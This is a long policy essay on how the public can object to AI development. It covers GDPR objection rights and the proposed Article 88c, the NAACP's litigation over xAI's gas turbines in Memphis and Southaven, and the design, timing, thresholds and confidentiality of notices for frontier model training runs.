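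Developers that sign the copyright chapter of the EU Code of Practice agree to follow robots.txt and to name a contact for rights holders. They also agree to accept complaints and deal with them within a reasonable time. A complaint has to be precise and well supported, so it resembles a documented objection, but it can only allege that the developer broke a commitment in the chapter. The developer decides whether to uphold the complaint and does not have to delay training in the meantime. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

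People whose personal data a crawler picks up have a right to object under the GDPR, but they may never receive a notice. A company that collects data from the web may not have to inform people individually if that would be impossible or take excessive effort, according to Europrivacy's summary of EDPB guidelines. Meta could email its own users, but a company that collects a local newspaper's archive has no address for most of the people named in it.

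### The proposed Article 88c

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR. It would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. In return, people would get an unconditional right to object. They would not have to describe their situation, and the company could not override their objection. The GDPR already gives people a similar right to object to direct marketing.

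Facebook users would have gained little, since Meta's form already worked much the same way. The article would have mattered more to people dealing with companies that had never offered one.

PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* (2026) reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor saw no need for the article, because companies could already rely on legitimate interest. They noted that the unconditional right went beyond Article 21 and recommended adding it to Article 21 rather than creating a separate provision.

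The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, kept the article in February 2026 but opposed it in a draft of 15 April. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* proved premature, as the Council changed its position again in May. Its new draft moved the clause on legitimate interest to a recital, which explains the law but has no binding force of its own, and deleted the unconditional right to object. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regretted both changes. He had supported the original as a bargain that gave developers a clearer legal basis and the public a stronger right to object.

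On 3 September the Irish presidency of the Council put the clause back into the binding text as Article 88 bis, according to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026). It did not restore the unconditional right to object. The position that the member states adopted on 21 October refers only to the ordinary right in Article 21, according to TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l'UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l'AI* (2026).

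Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) says Germany supported the AI clause. Both could be true, because the vote covered a package of changes and the German objections Rudl describes were about cookies.

Critics and supporters disagree about how much the clause would change. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, calls it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), he dismisses the promised safeguards as "decoration". noyb reads the clause as a presumption that an AI company's interests prevail. If TecnoAndroid describes the text correctly, that reading goes too far, because developing an AI system would not in itself be a legitimate interest. A company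 would still have to explain why it needs the data and weigh the effects on people. CERRE welcomed the Commission's version because it would reduce legal uncertainty for European developers.

European Law Blog argues more cautiously that the clause does not change the legal test. But if lawmakers single out AI as a suitable case for legitimate interest, regulators and courts may be more willing to find that the company's interest outweighs the individual's. The clause also covers the interests of third parties, so a platform could rely on it to license its users' posts to a separate developer. Users might then have to object to a company they have never dealt with, or to a licence they have not heard of.

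None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and it could still ask for the unconditional right when it negotiates with the Council.

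## How do communities object to data centres that use their power, water and air?

People who live beside a data centre can see it and sometimes hear it, while a person whose posts go into a training run may never find out. They also have older legal rights than Facebook users. Since the 1970s, American law has let the public comment on large new sources of air pollution and sue over illegal ones. The hardest test of those rights in AI so far is a dispute over the gas turbines that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed in and around Memphis, Tennessee. In early 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI.

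### What a training site shares with its neighbours

A large data centre draws power from the local grid and often uses local water for cooling. If it burns gas to generate its own electricity, people nearby breathe the exhaust.

xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, stands beside the historically Black neighbourhood of Boxtown. Early plans called for 150 megawatts from the grid, about a twentieth of the city's peak demand, and roughly a million gallons of cooling water a day. Colossus 2 lies just inside Tennessee, but its gas plant is about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi.

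The Southaven plant had 27 turbines when the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), the turbines could generate at least 495 megawatts, roughly what 400,000 American homes use on average. Each year they could also emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Federal law treats a plant like this as a major source once it can emit 250 tons of a single pollutant a year.

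The plant has since grown to 69 temporary turbines. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* gives the NAACP's newer estimate of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These estimates describe potential rather than measured emissions, and no court has tested them. Nicholas Mailloux, who studies air quality at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave some support for their scale. He said that about half the plant would rank among the 25 gas plants that emit the most nitrogen oxides nationally, according to IBTimes Australia's *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*.

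More than a million people live in the Memphis metropolitan area, which spans parts of three states. The NAACP cites several years of monitoring in which ozone, the main ingredient of smog, exceeded the federal limit in both Memphis and the county around Southaven. Nine schools are within three miles of the gas plant.

### Four ways to object

| Procedure | Who may object? | What can an objection achieve? | Does the project have to wait? |
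|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on an air permit | Anyone | Stricter limits, better pollution controls or refusal | Yes, if it needs a permit |
| Clean Air Act citizen suit | People the pollution affects, or a group they belong to | An order to stop or to fit controls; fines paid to the US Treasury | Only if a judge orders it |
| Protest against a water right (Nevada) | Any interested person | Refusal, a smaller amount or conditions | Yes, before it takes the water |
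| Utility commission case | Parties the commission admits; others may comment | Contract terms that protect other customers | Seldom |

A company that wants an air permit must model how its exhaust will spread and send the results to the regulator. The regulator publishes a draft permit, takes written comments for about 30 days and may hold a hearing before answering the comments. Michelle Taylor, director of the health department in Memphis, told the Tri-State Defender, a local newspaper, that the department gets everything from two-line remarks to highly technical arguments and has to respond to them point by point. South Carolina's regulator responded in the same way to comments on a computing centre in Spartanburg in its eight-page *Response to Comments on Air Quality* in 2025.

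An objector may win a tighter limit by showing that the company's pollution model left out a nearby factory, but objecting to the project as a whole is much less effective. Dries's *Officials seeks public comment on xAI air permit* quotes Taylor as saying that an air permit "does not mean a project is healthy or of benefit to the public interest". It means only that the application meets the legal requirements. Even a large number of letters saying that a neighbourhood already has enough pollution may therefore count for less than a single technical mistake found in the application.

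An objector who wants to bring a citizen suit over a breach of emission limits must first give written notice to the company, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and then wait 60 days, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). If the EPA or the state brings its own case in that time and pursues it diligently, the citizen suit cannot go ahead. The company can keep operating throughout. A claim that a company is building a major source of air pollution without a permit needs no waiting period.

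A judge can fine the polluter up to $124,426 a day. For one violation, a full year of fines would total about $45 million, roughly 0.2% of the $20 billion that xAI has announced for Southaven. An order to stop would matter far more than a fine, both to the company and to the neighbours, who receive none of the money.

Water law varies widely between states. When a company applies for a new water right in Nevada, the state advertises the application in a local newspaper. Any interested person can file a written protest, with reasons, within 30 days after the last notice. The state engineer must reject the application if the source has no unclaimed water, if the use would conflict with existing rights, or if it would threaten the public interest. A farmer with an older right and good records from her own well has a strong case. But a data centre that buys its water from a city utility usually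 needs no new right, so she would have no application to protest.

Utility commissions decide the terms on which private utilities serve very large customers. The utility files its proposal, and consumer advocates, environmental groups and other customers apply to join the case. The parties submit evidence and question each other's experts before the commissioners issue an order. In 2025 Ohio's commission made new data centres above 25 megawatts in one utility's area pay for at least 85% of the power they had requested, for up to 12 years, even if they used less. This protects households from paying for power lines that a data centre ordered and then did not need, but it does not let them block the data centre.

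Memphis residents could not use a state commission in this way, because the city owns their utility, which buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation. A developer that generates its own electricity also avoids much of the utility procedure. The air permit then becomes the neighbours' main chance to object, so it mattered a great deal that xAI started without one.

### Memphis: 35 turbines and a late permit

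An xAI subsidiary leased the Colossus 1 site in March 2024. The public learned of the project that June from a surprise announcement by the chamber of commerce, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. By August, 16 gas turbines were powering the site, and by the end of March 2025 xAI had installed 35. None had an air permit. The company relied on an exemption that let temporary turbines run for 364 days.

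Residents got a formal chance to comment only when xAI applied to keep 15 turbines permanently. The county health department received more than 1,000 comments (Hardiman, 2025, *Despite community concern, xAI gets air-emissions permit*). The NAACP demanded an emergency shutdown in May 2025 and sent its 60-day notice in June. The department granted the permit on 2 July. xAI promised pollution controls that would make the site "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country", according to the television station WREG.

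The NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed to the county's Air Pollution Control Board. The mayors of Memphis and Shelby County appoint the board's members. At a seven-hour hearing in December, the groups' lawyers argued that xAI had run the temporary turbines illegally and that the board should delay the permanent ones. xAI's lawyer replied that the law on temporary turbines was "clear as mud". According to the Tri-State Defender, the health department's lawyer said the EPA had told the department that such turbines needed no permit.

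xAI also argued that the air had improved since the turbines arrived. The Memphis Flyer reports that its lawyers cited public air data and a city study that found no dangerous pollutants in Boxtown or two other areas. This is relevant evidence about pollution close to the site, but it does much less to answer the complaint about smog, because ozone forms as exhaust drifts and reacts in sunlight, often miles downwind.

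The board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one. A month later, in January 2026, the EPA contradicted the advice the board had relied on. According to the NAACP, a new EPA rule confirmed that large turbines of this kind need permits even if they are temporary.

By then xAI had removed 20 of the turbines and had permits for the remaining 15. IBTimes Australia reports that the company removed the 20 only after the NAACP's notice. The notice may have helped, but xAI had other reasons to remove the temporary turbines. The permit for the permanent ones came about two weeks after the notice, and the exemption had a time limit.

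### Southaven: the same approach on a larger scale

On 25 July 2025, an xAI vice-president emailed Mississippi's environmental regulator about a plan to run turbines in Southaven, which he believed needed no permits. The regulator agreed four days later, provided that each turbine stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months. The first three turbines arrived on 1 August, and the neighbours had no draft permit to comment on.

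xAI had 18 turbines there by the end of October and 27 by January. A nurse who rents a home less than a mile away told the NAACP that she had to wear earplugs to sleep. In a separate class action, residents say the noise is nearly constant and has lowered the value of their homes, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

Mississippi did follow a public procedure for the planned permanent 41-turbine plant, which it approved on 10 March 2026. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI's personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026) describes a hearing held on election day, nearly three hours from Southaven, a few days after board members received 1,600 pages of public opposition. The centre, which represents the objectors, says internal emails showed the regulator was in a "rush", and that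 officials later admitted they had set the timetable to suit xAI.

In their appeal, the objectors make two technical points that the state should be able to answer. The first is that the regulator relied largely on xAI's own pollution model, which they say left out or understated emissions from other polluters nearby. The second is that the regulator didn't require xAI to obtain offsets, which are emission cuts by other polluters in the area. The county officially meets the federal ozone standard, but the NAACP argues that Mississippi's rules require offsets wherever measured pollution exceeds the limit, regardless of official status.

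The exhaust drifts into Tennessee, but Mississippi's permit board is not accountable to anyone there. LaTricea Adams, who heads Young, Gifted & Green, said that Memphis "was never given a seat at the table". Federal rules for major permits require notice to a neighbouring state whose land the emissions may affect. But Tennessee, unlike a state downstream on a shared river, could not make Mississippi pause and negotiate.

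### The lawsuit

The NAACP sent xAI a second 60-day notice on 13 February 2026, this time about Southaven, and sued on 14 April, the first day it could bring all its claims. xAI kept adding turbines and had 57 by June. By then the NAACP had also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop while the case continues.

That month the Justice Department asked Judge Debra Brown to let it join the case and end it. The department argued that enforcing federal law is the president's job, so private citizens cannot continue a suit that the government opposes. It also cited national security. A Pentagon official stated that xAI's Grok model had helped American forces fire more than 2,000 munitions in 96 hours during the conflict with Iran, and that a power shortage could hold back later versions. Mississippi added that shutting down the turbines would disrupt its economy. The law firm Greenberg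 Traurig (2026) pointed out that the government's position was hard to reconcile with the EPA's January rule.

On 19 October Brown allowed the government to join the case but denied its request to dismiss the lawsuit. She wrote that Congress meant people to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the law, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

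xAI had its own arguments for dismissal. It said that the turbines were mobile, that the NAACP had no standing (the legal right to bring the complaint), and that citizen suits were unconstitutional. Brown rejected all three on 30 October, as The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports. She reasoned that a turbine on a trailer is not a mobile source of pollution if it does not move while it works.

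Brown's ruling did not stop any turbines, and the injunction that the NAACP had requested in May was still undecided when it was issued. On 30 November the government was seeking permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). Mississippi's regulator told reporters that the ruling did not bind it because it was not a party to the case, and that it would review its policy once the litigation ended.

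Separately, xAI agreed with the regulator at the end of July 2026 to remove all 69 turbines, just before the first of them had been on the site for a year (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). It had shut down 11 by the end of August. The regulator then gave some of the others five more months because the permanent turbines were late. Turbines that needed no permit because they would leave within 12 months may therefore run for 17 months.

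The same regulator has been stricter about water. At a meeting in July, its staff learned that xAI had begun building on about 30 acres in Southaven without the permits meant to keep mud and debris out of streams. Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* reports that the agency is seeking the maximum fine of $25,000 a day. The company told investors it might owe as much as $6.1 million, or 244 days of fines at that rate.

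### Why notice comes late, and what people have tried

Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements while they choose a site. They have some reason to, since land prices rise once sellers know a technology company is buying. But residents then cannot find out which company is coming or how much water it will use. In 2025 officials in St. Charles, Missouri, would not name the company behind a data centre planned near the city's drinking-water wells. Residents protested, the developer withdrew, and in August the council banned new data centres for a year. A moratorium like this gives a town time to write rules, but it does not affect sites that already have permits or stop the developer from going to the next county.

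Some lawmakers have tried to require earlier disclosure. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill that would have made data centres give their water supplier an estimate of their water use before applying for a business licence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting rules without knowing how they would affect businesses.

Texas may go further. Gina Hinojosa, who takes office as governor in January 2027, has promised to halt all data centre approvals until the state passes a law to protect residents, and to make the centres disclose their electricity and water use, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX plans massive $24 billion gas-powered Texas data center* (2026). It is unclear how much of this a Texas governor can do alone.

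She may also be too late for the largest new project. SpaceX plans a $24 billion AI complex with 35 gas turbines at Starbase, its company town in south Texas. The city commission will consider a development agreement and tax breaks on 9 December 2026. *83 дня вместо нескольких лет* (2026), a Russian technology website's report on images of the site, describes several large buildings that went up between 4 September and 26 November. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer* notes that SpaceX owns most of the land in Starbase and employs most of its residents. A public hearing there is therefore unlikely to produce many objections.

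Some communities negotiate a community benefit agreement, in which a developer promises local groups money, jobs or limits on noise, usually in return for their support. Groups can enforce this contract without proving that the developer broke an environmental law, but they need bargaining power to get one, and they lose most of it once the data centre is built. A city can also direct money to nearby residents without a contract. In 2025 the Memphis city council set aside a quarter of xAI's city property tax for neighbourhoods within five miles of the company's site.

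### The case for building quickly

xAI told Memphis that it was investing billions of dollars, paying millions in local taxes and creating hundreds of jobs. It also said it was spending $35 million on a substation and $80 million on a plant to recycle wastewater for the local utility, The Independent reported. The taxes and the recycling plant are probably the best of these arguments, since a city that draws its drinking water from underground gains if industry uses treated sewage instead. Hundreds of jobs are few for that much money, though they matter to the people who get them.

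Developers worry most about delay. The wait for some large gas turbines now exceeds five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited by The Vanguard USA. A company that cannot power its chips has wasted much of what it paid for them. Opposition is also spreading. The research firm RegLayer counted at least 47 major data centre projects that faced permitting delays or organised resistance in 2026, TechRadar reports.

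xAI can also fairly say that regulators in two states told it that it needed no permits. A company should be able to rely on a written answer from the responsible agency. That defence is weaker for the turbines that xAI added after January 2026, when the EPA had stated its position in a published rule.

The public procedure itself would probably have added little delay. The comment period lasts about 30 days, while the temporary turbines in Southaven have been there for more than a year. xAI may have feared the outcome, since a permit would probably have required better pollution controls, which take time to install.

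### The model inside the building

All of these procedures deal with the site's physical effects. An air permit limits tons of nitrogen oxides whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a dispute over a water right is about how much water can be used. Residents of Boxtown could object to formaldehyde emissions, but no official had the power to consider an objection to what xAI was training Grok to do.

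The model came up in the Southaven case because the government cited Grok's military work as a reason to end the lawsuit. Brown wrote that she did not consider these national security concerns relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. She would presumably also have considered it irrelevant if a neighbour had objected to living next to a system that helps to choose military targets.

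Neighbours do not learn when a training run begins. The permit for the 41 turbines in Southaven will cover years of training runs, and xAI does not have to tell residents of Southaven or Memphis about any of them.

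## What should a notice of a training run say, and when should it be sent?

A developer that warned outsiders about a training run when it rented the chips could describe the power supply but would know very little about the model. Waiting until release would let it describe the model in detail, but by then it would already have burned the fuel and copied the data.

### Five possible moments

| Moment | What the developer knows about the model's abilities | What it can still change cheaply |
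|---|---|---|
| When it reserves computing power | Little beyond a rough size | The site, the power supply, the whole plan |
| Before pretraining | A forecast from smaller runs | Training data, security, start date |
| At checkpoints during the run | Test results for an unfinished model | The remaining data and later training |
| Before internal use | Test results for a working model | Internet access, tools, monitoring |
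| Before release | Most of what testing can reveal | Safeguards, who gets access, whether to publish the parameters |

The earliest notice is mainly for people near the site, who may get less warning than the long lead times for chips suggest. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. A notice at that stage can include little about a particular run, because much of the site's computing power will go to other work. At the three developers for which Ostrovsky gives figures, including OpenAI, the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development.

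Just before pretraining, the developer has chosen its data and can still remove some of it. An author who doesn't want her books used, or a health agency worried about papers on dangerous viruses, needs to object by then, as Meta's users had to object before training began.

During a run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which it can test. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice run lighter evaluations at chosen points during development and a full assessment before they put the model on the market, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A worrying result halfway through is useful, but a developer that abandons the run then has already paid for half the computation.

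If notice were due only at release, OpenAI would never have sent a notice in the Medicare case, because it did not intend to release that model. A notice due before internal use could also be late if the company took "internal use" to start when its engineers began working with the model, because agents can practise on live websites before then. A clearer time for notice is when a model first gets access to the live internet.

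A notice sent at release is too late for an author but not for a hospital that needs to repair its software. No single date suits both, so the developer should send the notice in parts. It would tell neighbours about the site when it reserves the power, send the full notice before pretraining, and send short updates before the model first goes online and before release. The EU's Article 52 notice can already arrive before pretraining, so the full notice would not require a new date.

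### How well can a developer forecast abilities?

The full notice would have to describe a model that does not exist yet. Developers can predict its loss fairly well, which is a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the planned size. It is harder to infer from the loss what people outside the company want to know, such as whether the model will be able to hack into a bank.

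*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) makes the best case for forecasting. It reports 130 experiments and finds that scores on several popular benchmarks rise predictably with the training budget. Its models had up to 17 billion parameters and trained on 350 billion tokens, or about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP by the rule of thumb given earlier. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be some 14,000 times larger. A leading developer has bigger test runs, but it too has to extrapolate beyond them.

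Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that when the mix of training data stays the same, models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities, even if their designs differ. The relationship still varies a great deal from task to task, and some abilities get worse as the loss improves. A developer that changes its data between the small runs and the large one therefore has a weaker basis for its forecast.

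Better methods are reducing the average forecasting error. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks, with a mean error of 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard formula. But the error could still be large on the one task that matters to a power company. The method also extrapolates from earlier measurements, so it is probably more useful at a checkpoint than before the run begins.

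Some abilities appear suddenly even though the loss falls smoothly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studies this in 466 training runs of a small experimental system. The forecasting methods that failed are as instructive as those that worked. Alarms based on a single signal failed on runs that only looked as if an ability was about to emerge, and a forecast tuned in one setting did not work in another. One method that had looked extremely promising failed its preregistered test.

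Training after pretraining adds uncertainty, because models that used similar amounts of computation can end up with very different abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates an upper boundary, the level that the best models of a given size reach, instead of one expected score. A notice should also give an upper estimate, because a hospital has to prepare for the most capable model that is reasonably likely, and a single middle estimate would mislead it.

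Outsiders could check these forecasts if they knew how large the run was. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses release dates as an input because developers do not publish the training compute of their leading models.

### A notice for one run

Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, each of which sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Its length is

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

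If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the run draws 140 megawatts on average, or about 490 gigawatt-hours over 145 days. The utility also needs to know the peak draw. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that average draw during training is about three quarters of the peak, which would put the peak here near 190 megawatts.

The example run's numbers are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million chip-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours to train Grok 4, at a cost of $490 million, though it warns that xAI's public statements were often vague. The example run needs about 347 million chip-hours, which would cost about $700 million at roughly $2 each, close to Epoch's rental price. At Epoch's figure of 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, the run would use about 6 million litres a day at the site.

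Suppose the developer plans to start on 1 September 2027 and sends its notice on 1 May. The entries below are invented, except for the quantities calculated above.

| Field | Public summary | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP; later training may add up to 20% | Parameters, tokens and the method of estimation |
| Site and dates | The county; starts in autumn 2027 and lasts about 145 days | The building; starts on 1 September |
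| Resources | 140 MW on average and 190 MW at peak, from the grid; 490 GWh; 6 million litres of water a day | Supply contracts |
| Data sources | Public web pages, licensed books and news, computer code; how owners can opt out | Full list of datasets; filters for dangerous biology |
| Expected abilities | Will probably find flaws in common business software without help; a one-in-ten chance that it can break into a well-defended network | Forecast scores with ranges; results of the test runs, the largest a hundredth of this size |
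| Safeguards | No live internet access in pretraining; 30 days' warning before any later access; outside evaluators get eight weeks before release | Security measures; how staff monitor the agents |
| Contact | A telephone line with staff on duty day and night | A direct line for national cyber security agencies |
| Deadline | Objections with reasons by 30 June; written answers by 31 July | The same |

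The EU asks for only the first of these fields. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) asks for a number to two significant figures and an explanation of the method. A developer that wants to contest its model's classification should also supply benchmark results or forecasts, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe its data processing and the tools it expects the model to use. The regulator therefore gets more information from developers who argue that their models are safe enough to be exempt from the rules than from other developers, who may provide only a single number.

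Some of the other fields come from a voluntary pledge made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their leading models, where appropriate before and during training. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists information this might involve sharing, including the location and owner of the computing cluster, the main source of energy, the security measures, and how many weeks or months evaluators will have.

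Filling in the form would take some work, but much of the information already exists. Developers that follow the transparency chapter of the EU's Code document their datasets, computation and energy use, and show the file to the AI Office on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The US Commerce Department expected that complying with its abandoned reporting rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, and thought at most 15 companies were above the thresholds (Federal Register, 2024). That much staff time is a small expense for a run that costs $700 million.

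The abilities field is the hardest to write well. A statement like "The model may pose cybersecurity risks" would be true of nearly every large model and would help nobody. The entry in the table is also uncertain, but a hospital group could act on it by asking why the developer puts the chance at one in ten, or by requesting early access to test its own network.

### Which runs should need a notice?

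The example run would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on its third day and California's threshold of 10²⁶ on its 29th. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, compare such thresholds to a speed limit, because drivers need a specific number even though nothing special happens between 65 and 66 miles an hour. They defend training compute as a first filter because it is clear, hard to evade and strongly correlated with advanced abilities. They would add tests of what the model can do, and they stress that officials must keep updating the threshold.

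The filter does catch runs that add little danger. A company that repeats last year's run with more Finnish and Swahili text could exceed the threshold without adding any threat to a hospital. There will also be many more such runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. The EU Code's safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A regulator with enough staff could sort through 165 notices, but a county hospital that received that many would probably stop reading them.

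The more serious problem is that a computation threshold can miss dangerous models. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets powerful abilities with a fraction of the computation. New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models when the governor signed it in December 2025, but the final version adopted California's rules on which models are covered and so appears to have lost that provision. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that developers will stop training just below the threshold and skip work that would have made the model safer.

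Specialised models can be risky at a much smaller size. President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. A model can also do better on a hard task with more computing power while answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that existing thresholds do not count this computation.

Experts who agree on using compute thresholds disagree widely about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international rules, four of which set thresholds. Two of the four would ban the example run because of its total computation, while the other two would allow it under a licence or monitoring. However, one of those two would ban the cluster used for the run, which is four times as fast as the proposal's limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

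According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no regime can independently check the figure a developer reports or confirm that the developer has disclosed every run.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) would make requirements depend on the developer rather than the individual model. It argues that a modern system's abilities come from a combination of models, surrounding software and computing power, so a rule about individual models would miss some of their sources. Under this approach, a leading company would give notice of a small distilled model as well as a very large one, but a newcomer with one dangerous model might not have to. Weil and colleagues preferred compute thresholds to developer-level ones, at least as of 2025.

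Other triggers depend on what the developer does with a model. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Another idea is to require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to help build its successor. Lorica (2026, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*) finds this practical in principle but asks who would set the criteria. He also doubts that anyone can define self-improvement clearly enough to ban it, since it is unclear whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline would count.

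That vagueness matters less for a notice than for a ban, because a developer that gives notice unnecessarily has only done some extra paperwork. A compute threshold is good enough to trigger the full notice before pretraining. The later warning about live internet access should not depend on the threshold, because a small agent can also break into a website. Any checkpoint that exceeds the forecast's upper bound should also trigger an update, whatever the size of the run.

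### What can stay secret?

Rivals could learn a lot from a complete notice. The run's size and start date would help them guess when the next model will come out, and a full description of the data would reveal part of how the model is made. Thieves and hostile governments would be more interested in the building, its security and the week when the finished parameters will first exist. Criminals would look for the list of software the model is likely to break.

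Publishing the county and approximate power demand of a training run reveals little that outsiders can't already find out. Epoch AI produced its estimates for Grok 4 without xAI's records, and large data centres are visible in satellite images. Developers have a much stronger case for withholding exact datasets, security measures and unfixed flaws.

A notice can have a public summary and a confidential annex, which keeps business secrets separate from what the public can read. The Commerce Department did something similar in 2024 for comments on its proposed rule about AI developers' reports. According to the Federal Register, anyone who submitted business secrets had to mark the confidential pages, cite a legal reason for withholding them and provide a public version. The department could have asked developers for two versions of their reports as well, instead of keeping the reports entirely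 confidential.

Putting details in an annex works better for some readers than for others. In the example, a hospital does not need the number of parameters, and a water utility finds everything it needs in the summary. But an author who wants to know whether the developer used her book needs the list of datasets, which is in the annex. Without it, she would be in the same position as the consumer association in Cologne, which had to argue against a Commission decision that Meta refused to hand over.

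A trusted intermediary could read the whole annex and answer narrow questions, such as whether a certain book is in the data. It could also tell a software maker about a flaw privately, before criminals hear of it. National cyber security agencies are an obvious choice for reporting flaws, but they are less suited to answering questions about the annex.

Using intermediaries also creates risks. A single office that held every developer's plans would be an excellent target for spies. It might also be slow, as the Australian government was after the Medicare breach, so it would need a deadline for forwarding urgent warnings. A foreign hospital might reasonably doubt that an American agency would put the hospital's interests first. Using several intermediaries, each holding only the fields it needs, would reduce the risk from spying and perhaps the hospital's distrust.

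The rules on rivers and hazardous activities take a simpler approach and require states to share in good faith whatever they can. A similar duty on developers would need no new office, and it would stop a developer from withholding a whole notice because one field is sensitive. But the developer would still judge its own claims of secrecy. If developers had to describe what they removed from a notice and why, as they do for California's release reports, the intermediary could check those specific claims against the annex.

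## Should training or release wait while objections are heard?

A notice sent on 1 May is of little use to an author or a hospital if the developer can start the run on 2 May. The developer should therefore wait for a fixed and fairly short time, mainly before steps it cannot undo. A wait of one to three months fits into the planning of a large run and costs little, but an open-ended wait could cost more than the run itself.

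### Waiting periods in other fields

| Procedure | Length | If the reviewer says nothing | Who can extend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merger review | 30 days (15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale) | The companies may merge | The agency, by demanding more information |
| New chemicals in the US | 90 days | The company may not start production | The regulator, by up to 90 days |
| First human trial of a drug in the US | 30 days | The trial may begin | The regulator, by ordering a hold |
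| National technical rules in the EU | 3 months | The country may adopt its rule | The European Commission or another member state, usually to 6 months; up to 18 if the EU is preparing its own law |
| Gene-modified organisms (Cartagena Protocol) | 270 days | The exporter may not ship | The importing country |
| US pre-release access to AI models (voluntary) | Up to 30 days | The developer may release | Nobody |

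Companies planning a merger know that the wait will end. *How Mergers are Reviewed*, from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explains that the agency can let the first 30-day waiting period expire, end it early or ask for more information. If it asks, a second period begins once the companies have largely complied, and it typically lasts another 30 days, according to FTC officials Petrizzi and Johnson. The companies may then merge unless the agency goes to court, as Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* notes.

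Chemical companies have no such certainty. Until 2016 they could start production after 90 days if the EPA had done nothing. Congress then required the agency to make a decision on every new chemical. The U.S. Code requires the EPA to refund a company's fee if it misses the deadline, but the company still has to wait. The refund has not worked well as an incentive. EPA officials estimated that they finished fewer than one in ten reviews on time between 2017 and 2022.

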